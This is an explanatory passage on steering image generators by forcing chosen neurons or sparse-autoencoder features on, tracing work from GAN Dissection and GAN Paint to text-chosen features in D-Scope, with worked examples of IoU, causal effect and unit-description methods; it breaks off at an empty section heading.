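# Steering image generators by switching on neurons chosen from a text description

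## What it means to force a neuron on in an image generator

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a written description, into a picture. Some neurons in the network correspond to things people can name. One neuron's value is high wherever the picture will show a tree, and another's is high wherever it will show a door. A researcher can interrupt the computation partway, set one of these values high at a chosen spot, and let the network finish. A tree or door often then appears there, even though the description didn't include one and the researcher didn't change the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

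In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) worked such controls by hand, using a fixed list of labelled concepts. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the user type a phrase such as "red dress" and had software pick the internal control that best matches it. The principle is much the same in both, and a made-up example can illustrate it. A generator has produced a picture of a plain lawn, and someone wants purple flowers in the grass.

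### Layers, units and activations

A generator computes its picture through a chain of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, combines them according to its weights and passes the results on. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a generator with 15 layers, which turns a list of 512 random numbers into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. In between, the numbers are arranged in grids. The first grid has 4 by 4 positions, with 512 numbers at each. The grids then become finer (8 by 8, 16 by 16 and so on) until the fourteenth layer has one position for every pixel and 32 numbers at each. The last layer turns those 32 numbers into the pixel's red, green and blue values.

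Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a patch of the finished picture. On the 8-by-8 grid, each position covers a square of about 32 by 32 pixels. The numbers at the same place in every position's list, such as the 65th, together form a channel, which is in effect a small map of the scene. Bau and colleagues call each channel a unit, and it is also called a neuron. The number that a unit outputs at one position is its activation there, so a unit on the 8-by-8 grid has 64 activations for each picture.

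In a network that recognises objects, a tree unit responds to a tree already in the photograph. In a generator, as Bau and colleagues point out, a unit can be active where a lampshade will be before the lampshade exists, and that activation is part of the computation that produces it. Changing an activation can therefore change the picture.

### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is made by training two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, the generator alone makes each image in a single pass through its layers. The GANs that Bau and colleagues studied took no text input. Each had learned one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens, and the random input determined which church or kitchen it generated.

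During a diffusion model's training, a fixed procedure gradually corrupts images into noise, and the network learns to reverse that process (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). To make a new image, the network starts with pure noise, estimates how much of it to remove, removes that amount, and repeats. Each repetition is called a denoising step. In the usual arrangement, described in *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026), these steps operate on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The text prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which mix information from the words into the image at every step.

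Diffusion is now the dominant approach to generating images from text, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to stable training, which made diffusion models easier to scale up than GANs. A third family, autoregressive models, produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text.

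Diffusion models also have layers and grids. In SDXL Turbo, the fast model that Surkov and colleagues examined, the parts they studied use a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. The difference that matters for forcing is that the whole chain of layers runs again at every denoising step, one to four times in SDXL Turbo and 20 times in the slower model it derives from. A change to an activation directly affects only the step in which someone makes it and reaches later steps only through the partly cleaned image, so Xu and colleagues repeat the change at every step. Because each step starts from the partly cleaned image left by the previous one, a unit both responds to what is already taking shape and influences what comes next.

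### Comparing a phrase with a picture

Choosing a control by typing a phrase requires a measure of how well the phrase fits an image. A shared image-text embedding provides one. One network turns images into vectors, another turns phrases into vectors of the same length, and training pulls each image's vector towards that of its caption. CLIP is the best-known example. *Paint by Word* (Bau, Andonian and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. SigLIP 2 is a later model of the same type.

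The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

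### Finding the control

Steering by neuron means finding a unit or feature that matches the phrase, forcing it on at chosen positions, and then letting the remaining layers generate the image.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues found the units for a given object using a separate vision program that labels the pixels of a picture as door, tree, sky and so on. They compared each unit's activation map with those labels and kept the units that overlapped best with the object. They could not use this method to find units for concepts the program had no label for.

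The candidates in *D-Scope* are features, which are recurring patterns spread over many channels. A second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder extracts them from the generator's activations. The phrase "purple flowers" has a vector in the SigLIP 2 space, but a feature's vector belongs to the generator, so the two are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues therefore gather the image patches on which each feature is most active and embed them in the SigLIP 2 space. They average the embeddings, giving more weight to patches where the feature is more active, and select the feature whose average has the highest cosine similarity with the phrase.

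For the lawn, the search might return a feature that is active on flowers of any colour, or one that is active on purple things, including curtains. Xu and colleagues warn that matching the whole phrase can favour either the object or the colour. Even a good match shows only that the feature tends to be active in pictures of purple flowers. To find out whether it produces them, one has to force it on.

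### Forcing it on

Someone also has to choose the mask, which is the set of grid positions where the change applies, for instance four positions in the lower left of the lawn. There are two ways to force the control on at those positions.

Replacement overwrites the old activation with a fixed high value:

r = k

r stands for the activations of the chosen units inside the mask, and k for the values that replace them. Bau and colleagues typically force 20 units at once, and they set k to each unit's average activation where the object is present. In the 2020 work, they instead used a level that the unit exceeds at only about 1% of positions. Either way, the value comes from the unit's own normal range. Setting k to zero switches the units off, which is called ablation.

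Addition keeps the old activations and pushes them in some direction:

h′ = h + strength × direction

Now h is the full list of numbers at one position, and the direction is a list of the same length, with one number per channel. When the control is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the direction is that feature's decoder direction. Surkov and colleagues use this form, with a mask that limits the change to the chosen positions. A negative strength removes the feature. Xu and colleagues scale the push to the typical length of the activation vectors at each denoising step, so a strength of 0.15 means a push 15 per cent as long as a typical vector.

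A toy layer with four channels, the third of which is the flower unit, shows the difference between replacement and addition. One masked position holds bare grass, and another already has a flower. Replacement uses k = 6. Addition uses the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) with strength 5, so it adds (3, 0, 4, 0).

| | Bare grass | Existing flower |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 5, 2) |
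| After replacement | (2, 1, 6, 3) | (1, 1, 6, 2) |
| After addition | (5, 1, 4, 3) | (4, 1, 9, 2) |

Replacement sets the flower channel to 6 at both positions, regardless of its previous value. Addition increases the existing value, so the position that already had a flower ends up at 9. Addition also changes the first channel, because a direction usually involves many channels. Addition therefore suits features, since overwriting every channel that a feature involves would erase whatever else those channels represented at that position, such as the light and the texture of the grass.

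### Letting the remaining layers draw

Forcing the neuron on is the only manual step. The later layers then process the altered grid as they would any other. The unforced channels still carry information about the slope of the lawn, the direction of the sun and the distance of the grass from the viewer. If the edit works, the flowers come out at a plausible size with shadows on the correct side, although the person steering specified neither. The later layers can also cancel the change and leave the lawn as it was.

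A diffusion model runs the same layers at every denoising step, with the same push each time, until the image is finished. Xu and colleagues keep the prompt, the starting noise and all other settings identical between the steered and unsteered runs, so any difference between the two images comes from the forcing. This includes off-target changes, which nobody requested, such as a purple tint on a garden fence.

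### Other ways to get the flowers

A user could instead add "with purple flowers" to the prompt and run the generator again. But the cross-attention layers bring the prompt to every position of the grid, so new words can also move the trees or change the light. Commercial editors have reduced this problem a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the September model as better at "editing only what you've asked for", and Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that developers using the November version can mark on the image exactly where they want a change. Someone who only wants flowers on a lawn therefore has little reason to work with a network's neurons. But forcing a neuron identifies an internal quantity that made the difference, and lets the user adjust it gradually.

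Retraining is slower and more permanent than forcing a neuron on. It adjusts the generator's weights, or adds new ones, until the generator behaves differently. *Concept Steerers* (2025), which steers with sparse autoencoders, lists as an advantage that its method needs no fine-tuning and no separate LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each concept. The autoencoder itself still needs training, and Surkov and colleagues collected activations from 1.5 million prompts for theirs. After training, the same dictionary of features can be used for many different edits.

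To force a neuron on, the user marks a few coarse positions in the image, and the generator fills in the detail. This gives the user less control than painting pixels, where they control everything but have to draw every detail themselves. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) caution on the *GAN Dissection* project page that their tool is "not like an ordinary paint program". For example, switching on the door neurons in the sky typically does nothing.

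### Adding an object, changing an attribute, changing the style

People use "edit" for requests that have little in common. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define them separately in their survey, *Instruction-based Image Editing*. Addition inserts a new object into the image, such as purple flowers on bare grass. Attribute modification changes the colour, material, texture or general appearance of an existing object. Examples include turning white flowers purple and the purple bed in *Paint by Word*. Style transfer changes the look of the whole image, for example by making the lawn and everything around it resemble a watercolour.

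The distinction affects where to force a neuron on. If white flowers are already in the image, a segmentation program can trace their outline to produce the mask. To add new flowers, the user must choose a region, because there is no outline to trace. Zang and colleagues note that accurate masks for newly added objects are hard to obtain even when building training data. A change of style needs no outline, because it applies to the whole grid. The best layer also depends on the type of edit. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found one block of layers most effective for adding, deleting and changing objects, and a later block most effective for colour, background and style.

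The difference between changing an object and adding one also affects how widely a result applies. The benchmark in *D-Scope* has 1,000 test cases, all of which alter something already in the picture: its colour, material, pattern, local appearance, or state and shape. A high score is good evidence that a typed phrase can turn white flowers purple, but much weaker evidence that it can add flowers to an empty lawn. A closer precedent for adding flowers is the 2018 experiment that made a door appear by forcing neurons on.

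## 2016 to 2020: units that draw trees and doors

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used an image generator to study what the neurons of a separate recognition network respond to. Most of their tests used CaffeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "candle" or "lawn mower", and has one output neuron per class. They searched for a picture that would make a chosen neuron highly active, a procedure called activation maximisation.

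A search that can alter every pixel freely tends to end in patterns that excite the neuron but don't look like any real object. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran the search through a generator. The generator G turns a list of numbers, the code y, into a picture, and the recognition network turns that picture into an activation for the chosen neuron h. They looked for the code that maximises

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

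Here Φ_h is the neuron's activation, ‖y‖ is the length of the code, and λ is a small weight (0.005) that discourages very large codes. At each step, a program works backwards from the neuron, through the picture, to the code, and calculates how to change each entry to raise the activation. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

Exciting the candle neuron produced a picture of a candle. The picture for the lawn-mower neuron also contained grass, which suggests that the neuron had also learned to respond to the mower's usual surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues then tried exciting two neurons at once. When they maximised the sum of the two activations, the neuron that was easier to excite often ended up more active than the other, so they penalised any difference between the two. One resulting picture showed a brambling, a small bird, with a gazelle's horns, and another showed the bird sitting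 on a dining table.

In these experiments the neuron belongs to the recognition network, and the search is for a picture that activates it strongly. Steering with a generator's own unit means setting its activation directly, which changes the picture without a new search each time. Searching for a picture that excites a flower neuron produces a new picture of flowers, while forcing on a flower unit inside the generator can keep the existing lawn and add flowers to one part of it.

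### Early experiments on a generator's own units

*Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* (2014) describes an earlier case of researchers setting single neurons in a generator by hand. The network drew a chair from a given style, viewpoint and set of transformations, such as a rotation or a zoom. The researchers found a specialised neuron for each transformation in one of the network's layers. When they increased the activation of one of these neurons and held the rest of the layer fixed, the chair grew, stretched, rotated or turned violet. These neurons passed on controls that the network already received as inputs, and they affected the whole picture.

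Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for channels related to windows in a generator whose input did not specify them. They drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated pictures and fitted a simple classifier to predict, from the activations at a position, whether it lay on a window. They then switched off all 200 channels with positive weights in the classifier. Most windows disappeared, and doors or mirrors replaced some of them. The layout of the rooms stayed similar, but the pictures looked worse. This showed that the channels mattered for windows, but the test removed a large number of channels, and Radford and colleagues judged the outcome by eye.

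### Scoring a unit against an object

*GAN Dissection* made this kind of experiment systematic. Bau and colleagues mostly studied Progressive GANs, which are trained on small pictures first and then on larger ones. The training photographs had no object labels. To find out whether any unit still corresponded to an object, they compared each unit's activation map with pixel labels from a segmentation program, which recognised 336 classes of object, along with some parts and materials.

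A unit's map is much coarser than the picture, so they first enlarge it to the picture's size. They then count every pixel above a threshold as "on". The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are both on and labelled as the object, divided by the number that are on, labelled as the object, or both. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

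For a small example, take a picture of 4 by 4 pixels and a unit with a 2-by-2 map:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 1 |

If each number fills a block of four pixels, a threshold of 5 selects the four pixels at the top left. Suppose the segmentation program labels six pixels as tree, three of them inside that block. The intersection is 3, the union is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7, and the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43.

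The published score sums the intersections and unions over many pictures before dividing, so a unit's score falls if it is active where there is no tree. If a second picture has no tree but the unit is on at two pixels, the intersection stays at 3, the union rises to 9, and the score drops to 0.33.

The threshold matters because a low one would count the unit as on across half the picture. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold for each pair of unit and object, using a separate set of pictures. They picked the level at which knowing whether the unit was on gave the most information about whether the object was there, measured as the mutual information between the two divided by their joint entropy. The 2020 work used a simpler rule, setting the threshold at the level that the unit exceeds at 1 per cent of positions.

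One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with 0.29. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and angle, so the unit wasn't responding to one fixed pattern of pixels. These are among the good examples, but their scores are still far below 1. An 8-by-8 map is too coarse to trace a chair leg, which must account for some of the gap. The bar for counting a unit as a match was low, with an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75.

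The matching units depended on the scene. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, and a conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body. The units also varied by layer. In a living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched edges, colours and materials. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a similar peak at layer 5 of a kitchen generator, which had 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material.

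### How good the labels were

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe, in one or two words, what each of 512 units in a living-room generator responded to. Participants saw the pictures that activated the unit most strongly, with the active patches highlighted. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed on a word. The segmentation method had a confident label for 154 of those units, and in a second round a majority judged each of 149 labels (96.8 per cent) accurate.

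That percentage covers only units for which people had agreed on a description, which they did for 201 units but not for the other 311. Of those 201, 47 had no confident automatic label. One of the 47 was consistently active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation program had no label.

In the five failures, people saw the 20 pictures with the strongest activations, while the program counted over 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in the top 20 but was active mainly on ceilings in the larger sample. Anyone who names a unit from its strongest examples can make the same mistake.

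### Why a matching unit may not be the cause

A high IoU shows only that a unit is active where an object appears, not that the unit causes the object to appear. Suppose two units are both active wherever a tree will appear, but the later layers use one to draw the tree and the other to darken the ground underneath. Both units get the same IoU, but switching off the second would remove the tree's shadow and not the tree.

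An object can also appear when its unit is inactive. In the kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, unit 314 was usually more active when the picture contained a large window. A simple threshold on its highest activation predicted large windows with 78.2 per cent accuracy. Yet the generator often drew large windows when unit 314 was inactive, so other units could probably draw them too.

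The way to settle the matter is to force units on and off and count what changes. For a set of units, Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect as

effect = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

x_on is the picture with the units forced to a high value, and x_off is the same picture with them forced to zero. At each position, s is 1 if the segmentation program finds the object there and 0 if it doesn't. E stands for the average over many random pictures and positions.

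To use invented numbers, if doors appear at 30 per cent of the tested positions with the units on and at 2 per cent with them off, the effect is 0.28. Bau and colleagues then divide this by how common the object normally is, so that rare and common objects can be compared. If doors normally cover 4 per cent of positions, the result is 7. This single figure combines how well the units add an object with how well they remove it, and a set of units might be much better at one than the other.

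### Choosing the 20 units

Single units tended to have too little effect, so Bau and colleagues looked for sets. A layer with 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Instead they gave every unit a dial, α, which runs from 0 (leave the unit alone) to 1 (force it completely). For a unit with activation r and a high value k for the object, the partly forced values are

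off: (1 − α) × r

on: α × k + (1 − α) × r

With r = 2, k = 6 and α = 0.5, the unit goes to 1 in the "off" picture and to 4 in the "on" picture. Because the dials move smoothly, a program can work out which way to turn each one to increase the causal effect. It adjusts all 512 together over many random pictures, and it minimises

−effect + λ‖α‖

The second term penalises raising α for many units, so units that contribute little tend to end with an α near zero. Bau and colleagues start each unit's α in proportion to its IoU for the object. At the end they rank the units by α and normally keep the top 20.

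Most positions in a church picture are useless for training the program on doors, because no setting of the units would produce a door there. Half of the training positions therefore already contain the object. At the other half, the object is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer were set to its high value.

The procedure uses the segmentation program twice, first to pick the units and then to measure their effect. That program can fail on strange pictures. It found sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, and Bau and colleagues had to filter out the units associated with the least realistic pictures before the labels made sense. The 2020 experiments did not use the dials and instead took the 20 units with the highest IoU for the object.

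### Removing trees, people and defects

When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 most tree-specific units in a generator of church pictures, tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 random pictures. Buildings and other objects changed little. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new picture showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues think this suggests that the generator computes more of a building than it shows. That may be so, but the later layers could also have filled the gap by extending the wall on either side.

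Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, and some other objects were harder to remove than trees. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues chose a separate set of 20 units for each of five kinds of object. Switching off the relevant set removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs got smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms.

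They hypothesize that an object is easy to remove when it appears in only some of the training photographs of that kind of scene. A conference room may or may not have curtains, for example, but it nearly always has chairs. This is plausible, but another possibility is that 20 units were too few for some objects. The dining-room generator had 31 units matching tables or parts of tables in a single layer, and the living-room generator had 65 matching sofas.

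The same operation can remove defects. One person looked at the ten pictures in which each of 512 units was most active and, in about ten minutes, marked 20 units associated with visible flaws. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Switching off the marked units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent when random units were switched off.

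This is a large improvement for ten minutes' work, but Bau and colleagues measured it on 10,000 pictures in which the faulty units were highly active. An ordinary sample would contain fewer flaws to repair. A later talk abstract, *On the Units of GANs* by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), gives different figures, 52.87 before and 32.11 after, but the proportional improvement is about the same.

Switching off more units isn't always the answer. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, tried to remove imitation watermarks from the pictures of a newer church generator, StyleGAN2. They marked the text in ten generated pictures, found the units that correlated with it best, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

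| | Middle of picture | Bottom of picture |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |

Switching off the second 30 units removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the churches. Presumably those units drew more than text.

### One set of units, many doors

The door experiment tested whether forcing units on could add an object. Bau and colleagues took a generator of church exteriors and chose 20 door units in layer 4, which has an 8-by-8 grid of positions. Each time, they picked one position, set the 20 units there to the same fixed values (their averages for doors), and ran the remaining layers to produce the picture.

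The new doors differed across the five buildings, each matching the wall around it in size, material, style and orientation. The project page shows a heavy, left-facing door in a big stone wall and a small, curtained, right-facing door in a hut. If a building already had a door, forcing the units on could make it larger.

The 20 forced values don't specify stone or a left-facing wall, so that information must come from the other 492 units at the same position and from the neighbouring positions, none of which the experimenters had changed. The door units appear to indicate roughly that a door belongs at that position, and the later layers determine what kind of door it is.

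In *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau compares the experiment with an old thought experiment in neuroscience. Jerome Lettvin jokingly imagined a scientist who removes all the neurons for "mother" from someone's brain, leaving the person able to recall their mother's dress but not their mother. Researchers can perform this kind of operation on a generator, and can also do the reverse by switching on the neurons for a concept.

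The experiment failed to produce a door at most positions. It worked on buildings, particularly where there were bricks or an existing window, but not in the sky or on trees. In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position of the grid in 10,000 pictures, this time forcing each unit to its 1 per cent threshold. They counted the new door pixels and again found that doors were easy to add over windows and nearly impossible to add in trees or sky.

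### What happens to a door in the sky

The units in layer 4 take the forced values in the sky as well as on a wall, so whatever prevents a door from appearing in the sky must happen in a later layer. To trace the effect, Bau and colleagues forced the 20 door units on at many positions and measured how much every later layer changed. They divided each channel's change by that channel's typical size so that channels with large numbers didn't dominate.

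On average, the small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers amplify the same intervention by different amounts in different places. This measurement doesn't rely on the segmentation program, which might miss a door in such an odd place.

Bau and colleagues say that later layers can "veto" the door. The word is a fair description of the outcome, though no separate check inspects the picture and rejects it. The later layers calculate their outputs from all the activations they receive, using weights learned from photographs in which doors are in walls, so door activations produce a door when combined with wall activations but more sky when combined with sky activations.

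This shows that part of what the generator has learned about doors is in the relationship between the door units and their surroundings. If the units held a ready-made picture of a door, forcing them on would paste it anywhere. The weights after layer 4 contain at least some of this knowledge. Successful steering therefore depends on where the units are switched on as well as which units are chosen. For example, adding flowers to grass ought to be easier than adding them to a cloud.

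The 2018 paper leaves open why a door can't go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. The paper's tracing shows where the effect is weaker, but it doesn't identify the weights or units responsible. It also can't distinguish a learned rule about doors from a more general failure to respond to unfamiliar combinations of activations.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Forcing a unit can put a layer into a state that no random input would produce. A large forced value may also saturate later neurons, pushing them to a limit where they stop responding to anything else, which may cause artifacts in the picture.

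In their own method, Besserve and colleagues generate two pictures, copy the activations of a group of channels from the second into the first, and run the remaining layers. This avoids inventing values, and the copied values at least belong together, since they occurred together when the generator made the second picture. Besserve and colleagues argue for changing groups because the activities of individual neurons can be too closely tied for anyone to change one sensibly by itself. They find the groups by measuring which parts of the picture each channel affects and clustering similar channels. This needs no segmentation program, but it doesn't identify which group to use for a door.

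*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* approached the problem through the weights. Bau and colleagues treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs. The list of activations at one position is the key, k, and the small patch of output that the layer produces from it is the value, v. Leaving aside some non-linear steps, v = Wk, where W is the layer's table of weights. To change what the layer produces for one kind of key, they add a correction:

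new output = Wk + Λ(d · k)

Λ is the desired change in the output. The direction d depends on the target key and on how keys normally vary. The product d · k measures how far a key k lies along d. If d is (1, 0), the key (1, 0) gets the full correction and the key (0, 1) gets none. An edit can therefore change one rule while leaving most others nearly the same.

They tested this on a relationship between distant objects. Forcing window units on adds windows to a kitchen, and reflections appear on the shiny tabletop. Removing the windows removes the reflections. After they changed the weights of one layer along a single direction, the relationship reversed, and adding windows weakened the reflections. This is good evidence that a specific rule about context can sit in the weights of one layer, but the test concerned light in kitchens and doesn't establish that the rule about doors is equally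 compact. Changing the weights also gives up the main attraction of forcing units, which is that the weights stay as they are.

In the kitchen example, the reflection on the table is an off-target change, because it appears in a part of the picture nobody selected. But it also makes the picture more believable, so anyone who counts off-target changes has to decide whether to count it as a fault.

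### GAN Paint

Bau and colleagues turned the method into a painting program called GAN Paint. The user starts with a generated picture of a building and clicks a button for a concept such as door, brick, tree, grass or dome. Each button stands for 20 units. A brush stroke selects positions on the generator's grid. The program sets the 20 units at those positions to high values to draw the concept, or to zero to erase it. The remaining layers then produce the new picture.

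In one example from the 2020 paper, a user brushes "dome" over the top of a church, and a dome replaces the steeple. The user can then add a tree or remove some grass, and the edits accumulate. GAN Paint sets the units directly, whereas iGAN, an earlier program that also let people edit by drawing, had to search for a new input to the generator to match each drawing.

Bau and colleagues describe GAN Paint on its project page as the first demonstration that a user could paint concepts onto an image by manipulating neuron activations. The chair network's zoom and violet neurons came earlier, but they changed the whole picture. GAN Paint let the user choose both the concept and its position, though the position was only approximate because the grid is coarse.

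The original program edited pictures that the generator had made. A 2019 successor, GANpaint Studio, accepted uploaded photographs, but it first had to fit the generator to each photo. Users of both programs could choose only from concepts that the researchers had already matched to units. Free text later replaced these fixed labels, which let users type phrases such as "purple flowers".

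## 2021 to 2022: from fixed labels to free text

GAN Paint could offer a button for "tree" because the segmentation program behind it had a label for trees. A user who wanted purple flowers needed someone to have included flowers in the program's list of labels.

In 2021 and 2022 researchers tried two ways to avoid relying on a fixed list of labels. One was to describe every unit in ordinary words beforehand, so that a user could search the descriptions. The other was to use CLIP, after the user entered a phrase, to score how well units or changes to the picture matched it.

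### Describing every unit in advance

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short description of any unit in a vision network. MILAN starts with the 15 pictures that activate the unit most, each with a mask marking the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1 per cent. It then searches for a phrase that fits these masked pictures, the unit's exemplar set.

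Vague phrases fit almost any exemplar set, so the search also has to favour phrases that are specific to the unit. It does this with a version of pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely a description is for this unit with how likely it is in general:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here d is a description and E is the exemplar set. The first probability, p(d | E), is the chance that a person who saw those regions would write d. The second, p(d), is the chance that a person would write d about any unit at all. With invented numbers for a flower unit, and λ set to 0.2 as in the paper, two candidates might compare like this:

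| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful objects | 0.03 | 0.02 | −2.72 |
| purple flowers | 0.02 | 0.0005 | −2.39 |

"Colourful objects" is the more probable caption, but people would write it about many units, so "purple flowers" gets the higher score. Setting λ to 1 would give ordinary pointwise mutual information, but Hernandez and colleagues found that this penalised common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions stopped being fluent.

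Both probabilities come from models that learned from human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues paid crowdworkers 8 cents per description to say what the highlighted regions had in common for about 20,000 units in seven networks. Three people described each unit. Of these units, 8,736 belong to two image generators, both versions of BigGAN, a large GAN that can draw many kinds of subject. One was trained on objects and animals, and the other on places. The descriptions include "antique cars" and "bus ceilings".

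### How far to trust the descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's output with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. On four recognition networks that MILAN had not seen in training, it scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while the one-word labels from dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. On BigGAN units, MILAN scored about 0.5 when it had trained on other units of the same network, and 0.34 when it had trained only on recognition networks. These scores aren't percentages of correct labels, and different people's descriptions of the same BigGAN unit scored only about 0.25 against one another.

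MILAN's small vocabulary is a bigger problem for search. When trained only on recognition networks, MILAN used just 202 different words to describe all 8,736 BigGAN units, averaging 2.1 words per description. The human descriptions of the 1,536 units in a single BigGAN layer contained 1,147 different words. A search of MILAN's descriptions for "purple flowers" could easily return nothing even if a suitable unit existed.

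Some of MILAN's descriptions were wrong. It described a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". People described one BigGAN unit as "sea life", while MILAN described it as "similar color patterns". In another case, the highlighted regions showed a crowd, but MILAN described them as "athletes", apparently based on the rest of the picture.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *CoSy*. They gave each description to a text-to-image model and checked whether the unit responded more strongly to the generated pictures than to ordinary photographs. Their main score is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does, so a random description would score 0.5. Across six recognition networks, MILAN's descriptions averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose from a list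 of candidate words, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95.

Part of MILAN's poor result may come from the test itself, since descriptions like "white areas" are hard to turn into a picture. Still, a description that can't be turned into a picture isn't much use to someone searching for a unit that draws something specific. Kopf and colleagues also tested only recognition networks, so their figures don't directly measure the BigGAN labels.

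### An edit, but to a classifier

Hernandez and colleagues used their descriptions to edit a network. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training pictures. In the test pictures, the printed name was random and usually wrong. The classifier had learned to rely on the text, and its accuracy on these pictures was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without the misleading names.

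They then searched the descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" and found 300 matches among the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points. They had used the misleading test pictures to decide when to stop deleting, and the gain was 3.1 points when they decided without them. Deleting units without regard to their descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions helped find the right units.

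This experiment only switched units off, and it did so in a network that recognises pictures rather than one that generates them. The obvious next step would be to search such descriptions for a phrase and force the matching generator units on, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

Even a correctly labelled BigGAN unit might not be a usable switch, because forcing it on could cause artifacts. *Rosetta Neurons (2023)* reports that overwriting units directly did so in large, diverse GANs. Its method instead specifies what the activation maps should look like and searches for a generator input that produces them, which takes 500 optimisation steps per picture.

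### Describing changes instead of units

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) came closer to steering from a stock of human descriptions in an earlier paper, *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*. They took 1,280 directions in the space of random numbers that BigGAN starts from, moved along each one in four kinds of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and market streets), and collected 5,120 descriptions from people of how the pictures changed.

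A typical description mentioned several things at once, such as snow, a blue sky and dark clouds. To separate them, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the directions for single words add up:

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building)

They then used linear regression to find the set of single-word directions that best reproduced all the directions people had described. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because "red" means a different colour in "red hair" and "red brick".

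To test a word, people were shown a picture and four altered versions, one of which had been moved in that word's direction. They picked that version 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The figure fell to 39 per cent when the direction came from a different kind of scene, and to 44 per cent for pairs of words. One pair, "purple" and "people", had never occurred together in a description, but combining them produced a purple market street full of people.

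Changes of colour and light were easier to recognise than new objects. Among the most common words, people recognised attributes 79 per cent of the time and objects 64 per cent. "Blue" in a kitchen scored 100 per cent and "table" only 13 per cent, which is below chance. These results suggest that this method would work better for "purple" than for "flowers". Also, because it changes the generator's input, which affects the whole picture, it cannot put the flowers in just one corner of the lawn.

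### Asking questions about activations

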